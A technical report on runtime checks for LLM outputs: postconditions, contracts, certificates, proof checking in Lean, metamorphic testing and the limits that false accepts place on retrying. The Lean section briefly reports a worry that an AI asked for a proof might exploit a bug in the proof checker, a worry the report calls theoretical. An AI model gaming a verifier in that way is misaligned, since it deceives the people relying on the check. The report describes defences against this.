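# Runtime Checks and Postconditions for Verifying LLM Outputs, and Their Limits

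## What a runtime check on a model's output is

A runtime check is a test that a program applies to a particular output of a large language model (LLM) before using it. An LLM produces text in reply to text, and programmers now call LLMs from ordinary software for jobs they once coded by hand, such as reading a form, choosing which tool to run next or writing a database query. Some checks establish only that the reply parses as valid data. Others recompute the figures in it, compare it with a customer record or send it to a second model for approval.

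Engineers also test models beforehand on benchmarks, which measure how often a model is right across many cases with known answers. A runtime check examines one reply that has just arrived. There is usually no known answer to compare it with, because the model was called to provide one.

An output *passes* when the check lets it through, and it is *correct* when it meets the task's requirements, whether or not any check tests for those requirements. Most of the trouble with runtime checks comes from assuming that an output that passes is correct.

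### An invoice and five ways to misread it

Suppose a company sends its suppliers' invoices to a model and pays from the record that comes back. One invoice, from Harlow Paper, bears the date 3 March and falls due on 2 April. It has three lines, of 40.00, 35.50 and 24.50, which add up to 100.00. Tax at 20% adds 20.00, so the total is 120.00. The generator, meaning the model whose output the program is checking, should return the supplier, both dates, the lines, the tax and the total. It could go wrong in these ways:

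- The total arrives as the text "120.00", where the payment software needs a number.
- The total is 102.00.
- The dates have changed places, so that the invoice falls due a month before its own date.
- The last line is missing and every sum has shrunk to match: lines of 75.50, tax of 15.10, a total of 90.60.
- All the figures and dates are right, but the supplier is Harlow Print, a different company.

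Whether the text "120.00" is an error depends on the task. Software that converts text to numbers would accept it, and the record would then be correct. The missing line and the wrong supplier are errors however the task is interpreted, and neither looks odd on the screen.

### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

The vocabulary for such tests is much older than language models. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wanted to prove by logic that a program does what its author intends, and needed a way to write down the intention. The modern form of that notation is the Hoare triple:

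$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

In the triple {P} C {Q}, C is a piece of program, P is the precondition, and Q is the postcondition, a statement about the input and output. The triple means that if P holds before C starts and C finishes, then Q holds at the end. For example, {y > 0} r := x mod y {0 ≤ r < y} states that dividing x by a positive whole number y leaves a remainder r that is at least 0 and less than y.

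Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets r to x and q to 0, then repeatedly subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y ≤ r. Hoare proved that at the end x = r + y × q and r < y, but called this a necessary, not sufficient, condition for correctness. If y is 0, the loop runs forever, and the triple still holds because it covers only runs that finish. The formula also relates the final values only to one another, not to the numbers the caller supplied. A program that skips the division and sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 therefore satisfies it too, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 < 1.

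The invoice record with the missing line has this defect, because its sums are consistent with one another but no longer match the page.

### Assertions and contracts

An assertion is a statement about a program's variables, placed at the point in the code where it ought to be true. Many languages can evaluate assertions as the program runs and stop with an error when one is false. In Python, with y positive:

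```
r = x % y
assert 0 <= r < y
```

Checking the assertion takes far less work than proving the triple, but the result is far weaker because it covers only the current run, not every input that satisfies P.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used assertions to divide responsibility between a routine and the code that calls it. His model is a Paris courier. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours, and owes nothing if the parcel is too heavy. Design by contract means writing such terms into the software itself. In Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, a routine that adds a node to a tree might carry these two lines:

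```
require  new /= Void
ensure   child_count = old child_count + 1
```

The caller must supply a node that exists, and the routine must leave the tree with one more child than before. The word `old` refers to the value when the routine starts, so this postcondition compares the result with what the caller supplied. The bug is in the caller if the `require` line fails and in the routine if the `ensure` line fails.

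Meyer held that a false assertion is always a sign of a bug, and that unusual but expected cases belong in ordinary `if` statements. Runtime monitoring was therefore mainly a debugging aid. Eiffel developers could switch it off class by class, and the default setting tested only preconditions. Once developers trusted a library, they could reasonably leave its postconditions unmonitored. Meyer also argued against scattering redundant tests through a program "just in case", because they add complexity and therefore more places for things to go wrong.

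### What changes when the step is a model call

That saving depends on code whose behaviour doesn't change. Hoare's paper opens by claiming that, in principle, one can deduce from a program's text every consequence of running it. For an LLM call, the relevant text amounts to "send this prompt and return the reply", and one can't deduce from that whether the reply will be a correct invoice record.

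Although the model is itself a program, with fixed weights and ordinary arithmetic, nobody knows how to carry out the deduction for a system of that size, and many applications sample replies at random anyway. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) judge that proving a whole pipeline correct in advance is currently impractical when it contains an LLM. They recommend monitoring the pipeline as it runs, as a complement to proof.

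*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 496 places where open-source agents call a model, treats the model call as the command C in a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}. The program inserts its data x into a prompt template π and sends the result to the model M, so C is M(π(x)). The answer can vary from run to run, and text inside x can steer it, so the postcondition Q "never holds by construction". A particular reply may satisfy Q, but the program has no grounds for relying on that until a check has tested the reply.

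For Weng and colleagues, a contract for a model call covers all the conditions the step relies on before, during and after the call. For the invoice, a program might confirm beforehand that the file contains a readable page, instruct the model in the prompt to give the total as a number, and check afterwards that it did. Weng and colleagues label conditions by how firmly they hold. A rule that money may go only to approved suppliers is prompt-only if it is just written into the prompt, because the model may ignore it. It is code-checked if the program compares the supplier with a list, so that only a bug in the comparison can let a violation through. It is capability-bound if the payment account cannot pay anyone off the list, so that no reply from the model can break the rule.

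Even the firmest level does not help if Harlow Print is also an approved supplier, because the rule then holds and the money still goes to the wrong company. *VerusEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating machine-written contracts for programs, makes the corresponding point that proof verifies the code against the contract, but nothing checks whether the contract describes the behaviour people wanted.

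The model call also breaks Meyer's rule about bugs. A wrong reply is an expected event, closer to a mistyped form than to a broken routine, and developers cannot debug the generator until its postcondition is safe to leave untested. The check has to stay on in normal use, and the program needs a plan for what to do when it fails. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, accepts this and attaches a success probability to the triple, estimated over N runs:

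$$P_{\text{succ}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{every condition passes on run } t]$$

This estimate is the rate at which outputs pass the contract. If the contract tests only the sums and the generator drops the last line of the invoice every time, the estimate is still 1.

### The parts of a check

Every check contains a predicate, a yes-or-no question about the output, such as "Does the total equal the line items plus the tax?" "Is this a good extraction?" becomes a predicate only after someone defines "good". A score, such as a model's stated confidence, becomes one when someone picks a threshold.

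The check needs evidence, and the output alone takes the least work to use. It is enough to catch the text total, the total of 102.00 and the swapped dates. It is not enough to catch the missing line, because a correct record of another Harlow Paper invoice, with two lines and a total of 90.60, could be identical in every field, and a predicate based only on the record must give the same result for identical records. To tell the two apart, the check must also use the input, which here is the page itself. If the page is a scan, that means reading it a second time, which is the job the company gave to the model.

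Outside records can help when the scanned page is hard to read. A purchase order, for example, would show whom the company bought from and for how much. If the output is a program, such as a database query, the check can run it on a test database and inspect the result. The remaining option is an LLM judge, a language model asked to accept, reject or score another model's output. The judge can look at the scan, but it may misread the same smudge.

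When an output fails a check, the program can reject it, retry, repair it or ask a person. *Error and Remediation*, part of the documentation for the output-checking library Guardrails AI, gives a more detailed list. The program can raise an exception, ask the model again with a note on what failed, fix the output in code, drop the offending field or return nothing. It can also just log the failure and let the output through. Guardrails AI recommends exceptions for complex applications, because the surrounding code can then handle each kind of error differently.

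Repair is the riskiest response. Turning the text "120.00" into a number is harmless, but overwriting a total that disagrees with the lines can add errors. If the generator misread the total as 102.00, the repair correctly changes it to 120.00. But if the generator read the total correctly and misread the second line as 33.50, the lines add up to 98.00. The repair then recomputes tax at 20% and replaces the correct total of 120.00 with 117.60. The record passes on the next attempt, although the tax and total are now wrong as well as the second line.

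Systems also differ in what they do after the last failed attempt. The algorithm in *ToolGate* (2026), a system for models that call external tools, tests a tool's precondition, runs the tool and tests a postcondition on the result before adding it to the program's state. If the postcondition fails, the algorithm tries another candidate tool, and it returns a failure when none is left. It applies no postcondition to the model's final answer to the user. Leoveanu-Condrei's layer can be set to return either the raw output or a safe default when the contract fails, so that the system keeps running. Later code then needs a way to tell checked records from unchecked ones.

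*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to build retries into assertions for DSPy, a framework for composing model calls. A failed `Assert` sent the model its own output with an error message and halted the program once the retries ran out. A failed `Suggest` retried in the same way, but then logged a warning and continued. DSPy no longer supports these assertions, and its *Output Refinement* page names two replacements, `BestOfN` and `Refine`. Both sample up to N outputs, score each with a function the developer supplies, and stop at the first to reach a threshold. `Refine` also feeds model-written advice into the next attempt. DSPy's published source code shows that if no attempt reaches the threshold, `BestOfN` returns the highest-scoring output without its score, so a developer who wants the program to halt, as it did with `Assert`, must test the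 output again.

### The four outcomes

An output is either correct or wrong, and it either passes or fails, which leaves four possibilities.

| | Passes the check | Fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | true accept | false reject |
| Wrong output | false accept | true reject |

A false accept is a wrong output that passes the check, and a false reject is a correct output that fails it. This report does not use the more familiar term "false positive" because "positive" means a pass in some papers and an alarm in others.

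Suppose a check requires the tax to be 20% of the summed lines, to the nearest cent, and the total to be a number equal to the lines plus tax. The correct record of the Harlow Paper invoice is a true accept. The records with the text total and the 102.00 are true rejects. Those with the swapped dates, the missing line and the wrong supplier are false accepts. A false reject can occur when a supplier rounds the tax line by line. If an invoice has three items at 0.99 each, each item carries 0.20 of tax, 0.60 in all, but 20% of 2.97 rounds to 0.59, so the check rejects a correct record of a valid invoice.

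A check can avoid all false rejects by passing everything, or all false accepts by rejecting everything, so judging it requires knowing how often it makes each error. The program can't measure this because it records only whether each output passed, and someone who knows the right answer has to determine which outputs were correct. A false reject is often found soon, because the record goes to a clerk who can see that nothing is wrong with it. A false accept goes straight to payment, and the company may not learn of the missing line until Harlow Paper writes to ask for the other 29.40.

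## What a pass proves and what it cannot prove

The tax check in the previous section rejected a correct record because the supplier had rounded the tax line by line, and it passed an incorrect record that was missing a line. The errors a check can make depend on how its condition relates to correctness.

### Necessary, sufficient and exact conditions

For a given input, let C be the set of correct outputs and A the set of outputs that pass the check.

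- The condition is *necessary* if C ⊆ A. Every correct output passes, so the check makes no false rejects.
- The condition is *sufficient* if A ⊆ C. Every output that passes is correct, so the check makes no false accepts.
- The condition is *exact* if A = C.

Suppose the task is to sort [3, 1, 2] in ascending order. One necessary condition is that no number is smaller than the one before it. The correct answer, [1, 2, 3], satisfies this condition, but so do [1, 2], [7, 8, 9] and the empty list, which has no numbers to compare. Requiring three numbers rules out [1, 2] and the empty list, but not [7, 8, 9]. The condition becomes exact when the output must also be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times.

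A condition can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a check on a sorting task requires the output to be a permutation of the input in which each number is strictly larger than the last. Every output that passes is correctly sorted, but the check rejects 1, 1, 2, the correct output for the input 2, 1, 1.

An output that fails a necessary condition is wrong. Every correct output is in order, so an output with two neighbours the wrong way round cannot be correct. Passing doesn't prove that an output is correct, because wrong outputs can be in order too. A pass rules out only the errors that would have disturbed the order. If the generator could only rearrange the three numbers, a pass would prove the output correct, since the other five of the six arrangements are out of order. But a language model writes a new list, and it can drop, repeat or invent numbers.

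A *sound alarm* is a failure signal that never fires on a correct output, in other words the failure of a necessary condition. The tax check was not a sound alarm, but a small allowance can make it one. Rounding the tax on one line to the nearest cent changes it by at most half a cent, so for n lines the check should accept any tax within 0.005 × n of 20% of the summed lines. On the invoice with three items at 0.99, the unrounded tax is 0.594, the record has 0.60, and the allowance is 0.015, so the record passes. With this allowance, the check can miss an error of a few cents on an invoice with many lines.

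Even a failed check shows a copying error only if the supplier charges 20% on everything and did the arithmetic correctly. If Harlow Paper had added up its own invoice wrongly, an accurate copy of the page would fail the check.

### Answers that a program can verify outright

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check exactly. Suppose a model outputs 83 and 97 as the prime factors of 8,051. A program can confirm that their product is 8,051 and that no smaller prime divides either one. The second check is needed because 1 × 8,051 also gives the right product. If both checks pass, the answer is right, however the model arrived at it. For large numbers, finding the factors can take enormous computation, but multiplying them is still quick.

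Some answers don't include enough information for a simple check to verify them. If a model says that the greatest common divisor of 120 and 84 is 12, a program can easily confirm that 12 divides both numbers, but 6 also divides both, so this check doesn't prove that 12 is the greatest. A *certificate* can help by supplying extra evidence with an output that makes its correctness easy to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call an algorithm certifying if it returns, for an input x, both an output y and a certificate w, so that a simple checker can confirm from x, y and w that y is correct.

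For the greatest common divisor, the certificate is a pair of whole numbers that combine the inputs into the answer:

$$-2 \times 120 + 3 \times 84 = 12$$

Any number that divides both 120 and 84 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 12 and cannot be larger than 12. No such pair exists for 6, because every combination of 120 and 84 is a multiple of 12.

A sorting program can return a certificate too. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of the idea, points out that confirming that one list is a permutation of another is essentially as hard as sorting. The check is easier if the program also reports where in the input it found each number. For 3, 1, 2, it would return the list 1, 2, 3 and the positions 2, 3, 1. The checker confirms that each number matches the input at the reported position and marks that position as used. If the program returned 1, 1, 3 with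 the positions 2, 2, 1, every number would match, but the checker would reject the output because position 2 was used twice.

A failed certificate doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. If the model gives the right divisor, 12, but swaps the multipliers, the checker computes 3 × 120 − 2 × 84 = 192 and rejects the answer. Passing this kind of check is sufficient but not necessary for an answer to be right. For a program about to act on the answer, a check that rejects some right answers is often better than one that accepts some wrong ones.

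McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in certificates to a bug in LEDA, a software library that two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, maintained. LEDA could test whether a graph is planar, meaning that one can draw it on a page without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that LEDA had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the code contained a mistake that took some days to find. Users had accepted the answer without evidence partly because they knew that the algorithm had been proved correct. LEDA's developers then changed the program so that it supported each verdict of "non-planar" with a part of the graph that cannot be drawn without crossings. A user has to understand why that part proves the verdict, but doesn't have to trust the program that found it. The same is true when a language model produces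 the certificate.

A short certificate may be guaranteed for one answer to a question but not for the opposite answer. For example, a choice of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula is enough to show that the formula can be satisfied, but showing that no choice satisfies it requires a proof that is not guaranteed to be short.

Blum and Kannan's program checkers work differently. As McConnell and colleagues explain, these checkers mostly test the output of ordinary programs, which supply no certificate, and typically rely on randomness. For example, to check whether a program's output C is the product of the matrices A and B, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices again. A correct C always passes, while a wrong C fails with probability at least one half, so the chance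 that a wrong C passes with twenty independent vectors is below one in a million.

That figure doesn't depend on how often the generator errs or what kinds of errors it makes. The randomness comes from the checker, so the bound holds for every wrong C, as long as the checker picks its vectors after receiving C.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can serve as a certificate if its author writes it in enough detail for a program to follow. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes its design, in which a small trusted program, the kernel, must check every proof before Lean's users regard it as established.

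On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. AI had written the proof, which came to 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that in a day, yet one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

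Their certification rested on several checks, each aimed at a different way a bad proof might be accepted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged all 175,187 modules compiling without an error. Compiling alone would not be enough, because a Lean author can declare anything as an axiom, including the theorem in question. Sutherland therefore listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

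The remaining risk was a bug in the kernel itself. Breitner recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people began to worry that an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner calls the worry theoretical, having seen no agent try this unprompted, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, in response. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. The communities ran con-leche, Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other people on the proof in question, and all of them accepted it. The checkers read an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

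No program, however, could confirm that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People had to check that, and experts in Lean and number theory had already done so. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that added the statement to Mathlib.

The risk is easy to see in an example from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural-looking version in Lean reads:

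```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless, since the kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is worse, because its proof passes.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics papers, 290 of them with theorems in Lean. Xena found that for around 38 of these, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a paper next to a verified Lean file could easily assume it does. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

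A proof checker verifies only the formal statement as written, and reading that statement can also be a big job. The AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

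### What a check on one output cannot decide

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given certain inputs, from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is right about the world. Koomullil attempts only computational verification. For example, Lean might prove that the evidence covers exactly 82.3% of the claims in an answer, by weight. But a machine-learning model splits the answer into claims and judges whether each passage supports them, and if it misjudges a passage, Lean would still accept the proof of the percentage.

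**Truth about the world.** Suppose a forger copies the letterhead of Harlow Paper, a supplier, and sends the company an invoice with a different bank account on it. The generator records the invoice correctly, so comparing the record with the page won't reveal the fraud. The check needs a source the forger doesn't control, such as the account number Harlow Paper gave when it first became a supplier.

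Even then, the check shows only that the output agrees with the source, which could be out of date. Human fact-checkers face a similar limit. Kekatos and colleagues cite an ethnography of American fact-checking organisations which found that checkers reconcile a claim with accepted sources instead of comparing it directly with the world. Koomullil's framework cannot catch errors that the model repeats in every sample and that match a corrupted collection of documents.

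**Omissions.** The permutation test catches a dropped number because the input is a complete list of what the output must contain. Most inputs are not complete in this way. If the second page of an invoice was never scanned, the record can match the scan exactly and still lack half the lines. Detecting the gap then requires other evidence, such as a "page 1 of 2" in the corner or a purchase order. Omissions from a summary of a long report are even harder to detect, because which points it should include is partly a matter of judgement.

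A check cannot confirm a prediction before the event. The record gives 2 April as the payment due date, and a check can compare that date with the page. If the model instead predicts that Harlow Paper will deliver its next order on 2 April, a program can confirm that the date is a working day and that the supplier promised it, but not that the delivery will happen.

A pass cannot prove that an output meets requirements nobody stated. Suppose the company paid this invoice last week, and a clerk scans it again by mistake. The new record is accurate, and every check passes. The company doesn't want to pay twice, but nobody wrote that into the task. Once someone does, the program can search past payments for the invoice number. But people often notice an unstated requirement only when an output violates it.

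A check that examines only one request and its output cannot verify a property that depends on how several outputs compare. Suppose a company uses a model to decide which suppliers get paid early, and wants small and large suppliers treated alike. One version of the model approves every supplier, while another approves only the large ones. Both approve a request from a large supplier, so the check must return the same verdict for both and cannot distinguish the fair version from the unfair one.

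Computer scientists call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property permits or forbids each run of a system individually, and the system has the property if all its runs are permitted. For example, one slow reply is enough to violate "every reply arrives within ten seconds." A hyperproperty applies to a whole set of runs, so one slow reply cannot show whether a system meets the requirement "replies take ten seconds on average."

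Consistency is a hyperproperty too. If the generator must return the same record for two scans of the same invoice, a check can detect a violation only by comparing the two records. Kekatos and colleagues note that automated fact-checkers generally don't record whether a reworded version of a claim would have received the same verdict. A program could test at least one rewording by submitting it and comparing the verdicts.

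### Sound alarms from changed inputs

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how an output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, if someone reorders the lines on the Harlow Paper invoice, the total must stay at 120.00. A test based on such a rule compares two outputs with each other, so it doesn't need a known correct answer.

The relation itself is usually the weak point, because people often guess it, and a violation may mean only that they guessed wrong. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) work in a field where they can prove their relations. Their generator turns a planning problem in ordinary English into an optimisation model, which consists of a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as cost, and constraints that any plan must satisfy. Solver software then finds the best plan. A generated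 model often runs without errors but solves the wrong problem.

The problem text gives each number a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. Li and Hai change a number, solve the generated model again, and compare the two results against what optimisation theory requires of any correct model. One of their examples is a bakery chain with three depots, Aston, Brook and Carle, and four stores. Brook costs $610 a week to operate and has capacity for 190 crates, while the second store needs 110. The cheapest correct plan is to operate Brook and Carle, at a total cost of $2,760.

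To try out the tests, Li and Hai swapped two numbers in a correct model, Brook's capacity of 190 and the second store's requirement. The capacity test catches this error.

1. The text says that 190 is a capacity.
2. Raising a capacity cannot make the best plan more expensive, because every plan that fitted within the old limit also fits within the new one.
3. The test raises the number, say to 380, and solves the model again.
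4. In the damaged model, this number is the second store's requirement. The four stores now need 640 crates, and the depots can supply only 590. There is no workable plan at all, which counts as worse than any cost, so the model fails.

The check did not require anyone to know that the right answer was $2,760. The report also identifies the number at fault, so a developer knows where to look.

For comparison, Li and Hai rebuilt a tester for missing constraints from an earlier system, ReLoop. It shrinks a capacity to a thousandth of its value and raises an alarm if the best result moves by less than 5%, on the assumption that the model must lack the capacity limit. But a correct model may have spare capacity. In the bakery problem, the best plan leaves Aston closed, so shrinking Aston's capacity changes nothing, and the tester raised an alarm on a correct model. Li and Hai prove that no choice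 of threshold fixes this. If a problem needs 1 unit and allows 1,000, cutting the limit to 1 leaves the result unchanged, so the only threshold that avoids a false alarm is zero, which never flags anything.

The measurements agree with the theory. Li and Hai's tests flagged none of 326 correct models, while the threshold tester flagged 54.9%. Li and Hai then made 6,947 mutants, which are models with one deliberate error each. Their tests caught 56.1% of the mutants with what Li and Hai call core errors, shown in the first five rows of the table below. The middle column gives the rates when the tests had access to a human-written formulation of the problem, and the last column gives the rates without it, as in real use.

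| Error in the model | Caught with a reference formulation | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Term missing from the quantity to optimise | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Limits of two constraints exchanged | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
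| Whole quantity to optimise doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraint added that never has any effect | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These tests can catch errors that a comparison with the known answer misses. Among the mutants with errors that the tests can in principle detect, 1,321 gave the right optimal value for the original numbers, so comparing values would have passed all of them. The tests caught 40.4% of these because changing the numbers exposed the errors.

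Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind cannot detect certain errors. If a model doubles every cost, each comparison between two results comes out as before, so the tests still pass. Li and Hai call this error harmless because the best plan stays the same, but a budget that uses the doubled cost would be wrong. An extra constraint that has no effect at any of the tested numbers also goes undetected, and it might matter at untested numbers. Tests that vary one number at a time miss a single price that is ten times too large, because raising the price still pushes the cost in the right direction. Swapping all the numbers of two interchangeable products can expose this error. In a correct model the swap only changes the names, so the cost must stay the same, but in the faulty model the cost generally changes.

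Missing constraints are the most troubling case, because the tests catch none of these errors in real use. The bakery problem has a rule that a depot can ship only if the chain operates it. When Li and Hai deleted this rule for the Brook depot, the best cost fell by $610, from $2,760 to $2,150, because the new plan ships bread from Brook without paying to open it. The damaged model still passes both tests, since raising Brook's capacity cannot make the plan more expensive and raising a store's requirement cannot make it less expensive. It is a correct model of a different problem, in which Brook costs nothing to run, and it responds to every change as a correct model of that problem should. A reference formulation could reveal the missing rule. Without one, nothing in the model shows that a rule is missing, and only someone who already knows the right cost would notice that $2,150 is too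 low.

The guarantee against false alarms also depends on identifying the role of each number correctly. In the main experiment, the roles came from human annotations. In real use, a language model reads them from the text, and it can mistake a rate for a capacity. On one benchmark, 562 generated models gave the right value, and the tests flagged 155 of them. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 and judged that 119 were faithful to the text and had been flagged because of incorrect roles. Another 31 had a different fault from the one reported, and only 5 had the reported fault. Skipping a test whenever the generated model's use of a number contradicts its supposed role reduced the flags from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

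## How likely an output is to be right once it has passed

Most checks let some wrong outputs through, so a pass is only evidence that the output is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on the check and on how often the generator is right to begin with.

### The precision of a pass

The *precision of a pass* is the share of passing outputs that are correct. Three probabilities determine it:

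- *p* is the chance that an output is correct, before any check.
- *t* is the chance that a correct output passes.
- *f* is the chance that a wrong output passes.

A sound alarm has t = 1, because it never fires on a correct output, and a sufficient condition has f = 0. An output is correct and passes with probability tp. It is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The precision is therefore

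$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a check on invoice records has t = 0.95 and f = 0.30, and two companies each run it on 1,000 records. One company's generator is right 80% of the time, and the other's is right 30% of the time.

| | p = 0.80 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records that pass | 760 | 285 |
| Wrong records that pass | 60 | 210 |
| All records that pass | 820 | 495 |
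| Precision of a pass | 93% | 58% |

The check has the same error rates at both companies, but a record that passes is very likely to be right at one and only slightly more likely to be right than wrong at the other. A vendor who advertises that a check "catches 70% of errors" has given only f, which is not enough to work out the precision.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. A pass multiplies the odds by t/f, which is about 3.2 here. At p = 0.80 the odds rise from 4 to about 12.7, and at p = 0.30 they rise from 0.43 to about 1.36. If t = f, the odds don't change, and the check is no better than passing outputs at random. The check would have to pass a tenth as many wrong records (f = 0.03) for the weaker generator to reach a precision of 93%.

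Unless someone marks a sample of outputs as right or wrong, the company knows only how often outputs pass, and that rate doesn't determine the precision. The 82% pass rate in the table could also come from a generator that is right half the time and a check with t = 1 and f = 0.64, and then the precision would be only 61%.

### The ceiling on retrying

When an output fails, the usual response is to try again, and with enough tries even a weak model may produce a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 128 problems from the maths benchmark MATH up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 tries, and on 98.44% with 10,000.

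That measures what the model produced, but a program still has to choose one answer to use. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and the one that a scoring model ranked highest. Over the same range of tries, the best improvement from any of their selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

If a check sometimes passes wrong outputs, drawing more outputs does not make a passing one more likely to be right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first set out this general limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often the program ends up with a correct output.

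Suppose a program makes up to N independent tries at a task and uses the first output that passes. On each try, let a = tp be the chance that the output is correct and passes, and let s = tp + f(1 − p) be the chance that it passes at all. For the program to end with a correct output from try k, the first k − 1 outputs must fail, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and the next must be correct and pass, which has probability a. Adding this up over all N tries gives

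$$S_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-s)^{k-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction a/s is the precision of a pass. The bracket is the chance that at least one of the N outputs passes. More tries push the bracket towards 1, but they leave the fraction alone, so success can approach the precision and never exceed it. For the generator with p = 0.30 above, the results are:

| Tries allowed | Correct output used | Wrong output used | Nothing passes |
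|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 21.0% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 31.6% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 41.0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 42.4% | 0.1% |

Ten outputs from this generator would include a correct one 97% of the time, but the program uses a correct one only 57.5% of the time, because a wrong output often passes the check first. The share of tasks that end in a false accept rises with each extra try and doubles between one try and ten.

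Iyengar states the formula for a program that draws all N outputs and picks at random among those that pass. Stopping at the first pass gives the same result, because the outputs come in random order and the first to pass is therefore a random choice among those that would pass. So a program gains nothing by drawing more outputs after one has passed. In simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success with 5% to 25% less computation. If the check produces a score and the program takes the top-scoring output, the ceiling is instead the precision among outputs with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower.

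The ceiling matters little when f is small and tries are few. Iyengar proves that false accepts lower the success rate after N tries by at most N × f(1 − p), compared with a check that has the same t and no false accepts. With p = 0.30 and f = 0.01, ten tries lose at most 7 percentage points. When f = 0, as with the prime factors and certificates described earlier, the ceiling is 100%, and a program can safely retry until an output passes.

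*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance from p to the ceiling the *verifier gain*. It is 13 percentage points for the generator with p = 0.80 and 28 for the one with p = 0.30, so the check helps the weaker generator more but still leaves it far less reliable. The paper's measurements used language models as the checks, across 144 pairings of generator and checker. The gain predicted how much retrying improved accuracy, and did so better with ten tries than with three.

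The ceiling also limits how far retries can replace a better model. The generator in the table can never beat 58%, so no number of retries will make it as accurate as a model that is right 60% of the time on a single unchecked try. Stroebl and colleagues found the same limit in practice on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python programming problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They used the original tests as the check and the much larger set in an extended version, HumanEval+, to decide whether a program was correct. For some weaker models, the programs that passed the check were correct less often than a single try by GPT-4o, so these models could not have matched it by retrying.

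### What a second try selects

So far p has been the same for every task. In practice it varies, because some invoices are crisp and others are smudged, and this variation makes retrying worse than the formula for a single value of p suggests.

Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices. The generator reads half of them correctly 95% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. The check passes every correct record and 20% of wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.2. On the first try:

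- Of the 5,000 clear invoices, 4,750 records are correct and pass. Another 250 are wrong, of which 50 pass and 200 fail.
- Of the 5,000 smudged invoices, 250 records are correct and pass. The other 4,750 are wrong, of which 950 pass and 3,800 fail.

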